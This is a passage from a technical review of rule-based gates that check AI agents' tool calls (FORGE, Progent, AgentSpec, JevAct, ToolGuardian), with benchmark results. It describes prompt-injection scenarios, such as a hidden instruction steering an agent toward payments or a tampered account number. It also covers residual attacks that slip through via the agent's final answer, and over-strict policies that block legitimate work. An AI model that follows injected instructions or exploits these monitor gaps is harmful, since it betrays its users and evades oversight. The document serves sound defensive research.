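| Airline: tasks solved in all four trials | 58.0% | 67.3% |
| Retail: average success | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| Retail: tasks solved in all four trials | 71.9% | 74.6% |

The airline gain varied by model. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0 to 77.5 percent, while Gemini's fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent. The gain came entirely from combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked an action. Success in these rose from 38.6 to 69.7 percent, and in the others it stayed at 84.8 percent.

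FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agents still completed the task in 52 of those. They had often tried to cancel an ineligible booking or add baggage the customer hadn't requested. τ²-bench compares the final database with the correct one, so allowing such a call would usually have made the agent fail the task. FORGE explained why it blocked the call, which gave the agent a chance to correct itself.

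These scores miss some violations. In 17 retail trials without FORGE, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those trials received full marks. The scores therefore don't reflect the benefit of a gate that prevents such violations.

People wrote the rules for this test, but Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline policy into rules five times, and tested each version in 15 simulated conversations. The agents succeeded in all 15 with the hand-written rules and in 10 to 15 with the translated rules, depending on the version. Seven of the eight failures occurred on one task, where the gate refused a legitimate cancellation.

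The airline accepts several grounds for cancelling. One of them, travel insurance, requires a covered reason such as illness. The faulty translations required such a reason for every cancellation, or required the customer's latest message to confirm that reason. The developers had checked the rules against a language model's verdicts on recorded calls, but these included only three cancellations, all improper, so a rule that banned every cancellation would have passed.

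### Prompt injection: refusing calls that the task needs

Palumbo and colleagues ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks five times each with GPT-4o. They compared two sets of rules, both written in Datalog and run by FORGE.

Under the first set, the provenance policy, the user must have asked for each kind of action the agent takes, and the action's destination or target must come from the user or a trusted record. If the user identifies a target indirectly, as in "delete the largest file", the gate finds the largest file in the file listing and checks that the agent chose it.

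The second set is the information-flow policy of an earlier system, FIDES. It forbids the agent from taking any consequential action once its context contains untrusted text, and from disclosing confidential data to any destination not cleared to receive it.

In all the results below, the system also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into AgentDojo. The second row adds a list of permitted tools, which a language model chose based on the user's request.

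| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With a list of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| With FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The provenance policy stopped most of the remaining attacks but also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 21 percentage points. Most of the contrast with customer service comes from how often the agent completed a task after a refusal. FORGE refused a call in 151 of the 485 ordinary runs, and the agent completed the task in only 36 of these, or 24 percent, compared with 76 percent for the airline.

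Many tasks require details that the agent finds in a message or document, as in Yu and colleagues' Slack tests. Suppose Ana asks the office agent to pay a new supplier's invoice, and the account number appears only in the invoice. An attacker could have altered that number, so the provenance policy blocks the payment. The agent can't fix this by trying again, because no trusted source contains the number. The airline agent, however, can usually ask the customer a question or leave out the baggage. Some of the difference may come from the models, since GPT-4o is older than the three in the customer-service test.

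The information-flow policy refused calls in 287 ordinary runs, and the agent completed only 10 of those tasks. Overall, the agent's completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than under the provenance policy, with no measurable gain in security. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks every call the attacker wanted. Without those cases, attacks succeeded in 0.2 percent of runs under the provenance policy and 0.3 percent under the stricter information-flow policy. In all the remaining successes, the agent recommended what the attacker wanted in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check in this setup.

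Both policies used the same language, engine and event graph, so the difference comes from what their rules check. One label for the whole context is too coarse for an agent that has to read other people's text. The model-chosen tool list is a less disruptive compromise. For every hundred of each, the provenance policy prevents about two more attacks than the tool list but loses 11 more ordinary tasks. That may be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but hardly for one that only books meeting rooms.

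### Progent and AgentSpec: rules on single calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call without the event graph. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on that tool's arguments. For example, a rule can allow the agent to send a message if the recipient is Ana. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Fixed code applies the rules, but a language model writes them for each task, initially from the user's request alone.

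The model may propose new rules as the agent learns more. Suppose Ana asks the agent to work through a to-do list that Ben emailed to her. The first policy allows only opening that email. If the list mentions a report for Chen, the model may propose letting the agent send messages. If the agent later learns Chen's address, the model may propose restricting messages to that address. A hidden instruction could also lead the model to propose access to payments.

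While the agent works, an SMT solver checks whether each proposed policy allows any call that the current one doesn't. Cedar's analyser can make the same comparison after a policy edit. If the proposed policy allows no new calls, it only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. The solver can determine whether a permission is new, but not whether the task needs it. New access to messages and new access to payments both count as expansions, so the approver has to distinguish between them.

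With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent, while the agents remained about as useful. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing and the improvement came from the rules the model wrote. The initial policy alone, without updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The reviewer had few expansions to consider, since they made up only 6 percent of updates.

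*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees hold only if its policies are correct and complete, and that they don't cover the agent's written answers. FORGE's remaining failures on AgentDojo were in such answers.

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has three parts: an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. One example is triggered by a bank transfer and asks the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the family. The logic is very simple, because a rule applies when all its conditions are true. Most of a rule's meaning is in the conditions, which are small programs written by a person or a language model. A rule can also respond by prompting the agent's own model to reconsider, and the model then chooses the next step.

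Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on a simulated household robot. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. Much depends on the rules' conditions. In tests on an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 24 programs in one category for a risky way of loading data. Wang and colleagues inspected all 24, found them harmless and let them run.

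### A Boolean rule with a model's answers

Some conditions depend on a conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to a cancellation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a "decision gate" that gives these conditions to a small model. Before deployment, a large model turns the policy into three things for each tool that changes data:

- code that checks dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records,
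- yes-or-no questions about the conversation and the proposed call, and
- a Boolean rule that combines the answers.

The rule for an airline cancellation requires, among other things, that the customer asked for and confirmed it, that no part of the journey has been flown, and that at least one ground for cancelling applies. The small model returns a probability for each answer. JevAct treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is at most 5 percent, so an uncertain answer generally counts in favour of allowing the call.

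If the code finds a violation or the Boolean rule is false, JevAct sends the call back to the agent with an explanation. It does this at most twice, and a third attempt goes through unchecked. JevAct can therefore correct an agent but can't guarantee that a forbidden call never runs.

In one test, GPT-4.1 attempted each of the 50 airline tasks once in each setup:

| Check before each change | Tasks completed |
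|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Small model's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Every call sent back once | 50.0% |

The code accounts for most of the gain. When the model's answers were added, the agent solved only two more tasks, which could be chance. For GPT-4.1, simply asking for a second attempt did not help, so the content of the checks mattered. For another agent model, gpt-oss-120b, sending every call back once helped as much as the full gate.

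The first version of the code also sometimes treated an error message as a customer's record, or used a booking that a later result had replaced. After one round of repairs, the share of correct calls it wrongly flagged fell from 11.3 to 1.4 percent.

A larger gap remained because the compiled questions came from the policy and not from the customer's request. Of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled sample, 42 failed none of these questions. For example, a booking for the wrong day can comply with every company rule.

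### ToolGuardian: three ways to judge the same facts

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave three kinds of judge the same facts and policy aims. The first used answer-set programming, which resembles Datalog with negation but also accepts rule sets with several solutions, such as the rule about employees who audit each other. The second was ordinary Python code with risk scores and thresholds, and the third was the language model gpt-oss-120b.

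The judges' first task was to decide which tools an agent should be able to use at all. Eight of the 16 tools were harmless, and the other eight were real tools altered to do something malicious while keeping their original descriptions. The judges received more evidence in each round, and the table shows how often they were right.

| Evidence so far | Answer-set rules | Python code | Language model |
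|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Record of system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Effects seen in trial runs | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Analysis of the source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

With 16 tools, one tool changes a score by about 6 points, but the evidence the judges saw affected their scores much more than the choice of judge did. With descriptions alone, every judge did no better than guessing. After the trial runs, all three judged 14 of the 16 tools correctly. Adding the source code made them less accurate, because it showed that some harmless tools could also run other programs or contact outside servers, and the judges rejected more of those tools.

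The second task was to judge actions in 20 situations, eight of which involved several steps. For instance, an agent may be allowed to read a database and update a project page, but not to copy database records onto that page. All three judges got every case right. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the situations and the rules together, so this result mainly confirms that the rules worked as the two intended.

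Without the rules about combined actions, the Python code judged only four of the eight multi-step situations correctly. Without explicit rules, the language model's overall score fell to 75 percent, although it still had all the facts. A judge therefore needs a complete set of rules as well as good evidence. With both, a logic solver decided these cases no better than the other judges, but it gives the same answer every time and can show which rule led to it.

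### Is the solver or the supply of facts the bottleneck?

The gates leave different decisions to a language model.

| Gate | Decided by rules or fixed code | Decided by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | which labels reach an action, and the verdict | any condition the rule author assigns to a model |
| Progent | whether a call fits the policy, and whether an update expands it | what the policy contains |
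| AgentSpec | whether all conditions of a rule are true | the next step, if the rule tells the agent to reconsider |
| JevAct | facts in tool records, and how the answers combine | questions about the conversation |
| ToolGuardian with answer-set rules | the verdict | nothing |

The first entry for FORGE in the last column matters when rules depend on what a text means. In one deployment, a Datalog rule relies on a model to judge whether a message about someone's calendar reveals why that person is busy. Palumbo and colleagues note that the model can miss such a reason, and the rule then allows the private information to be sent.

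Evaluating the logical rules takes very little time. With 32 airline agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took 0.19 milliseconds, or 0.72 milliseconds including communication with the agent. A hundred such checks would add less than a tenth of a second to a task that takes about 70 seconds. Wang and colleagues report delays of milliseconds for AgentSpec, and Ravindran and Deochake found the answer-set solver's time negligible. JevAct's small model, by contrast, took 2.72 seconds per request on a single graphics processor that handled four requests at a time.

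Most of the delay under FORGE comes from the extra work agents do after a refusal. In a test with five cooperating agents that assess drug side effects, FORGE required an approval before each agent queried a government database. It blocked 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials, and each time the agent had to request approval and try again. The average trial took 67.3 seconds, compared with 59.4 without FORGE, and all 15 answers were still correct.

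Solver time could matter more in long sessions. A model's reply depends on every message in its history, so the number of links in FORGE's graph can grow with the square of the number of events. A session with 1,000 events can have up to about 500,000 links, and one with 10,000 events up to about 50 million. Palumbo and colleagues suggest updating earlier results instead of recomputing them, but FORGE does not yet do this.

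For tasks of the length tested so far, the practical limit is the supply of correct facts and rules, which a faster solver would not have provided. ToolGuardian's judges lacked information about what a tool does when it runs, and JevAct could not detect that the customer wanted a different day. The gate needed a trusted record of the new supplier's account number before it could let the office agent pay.
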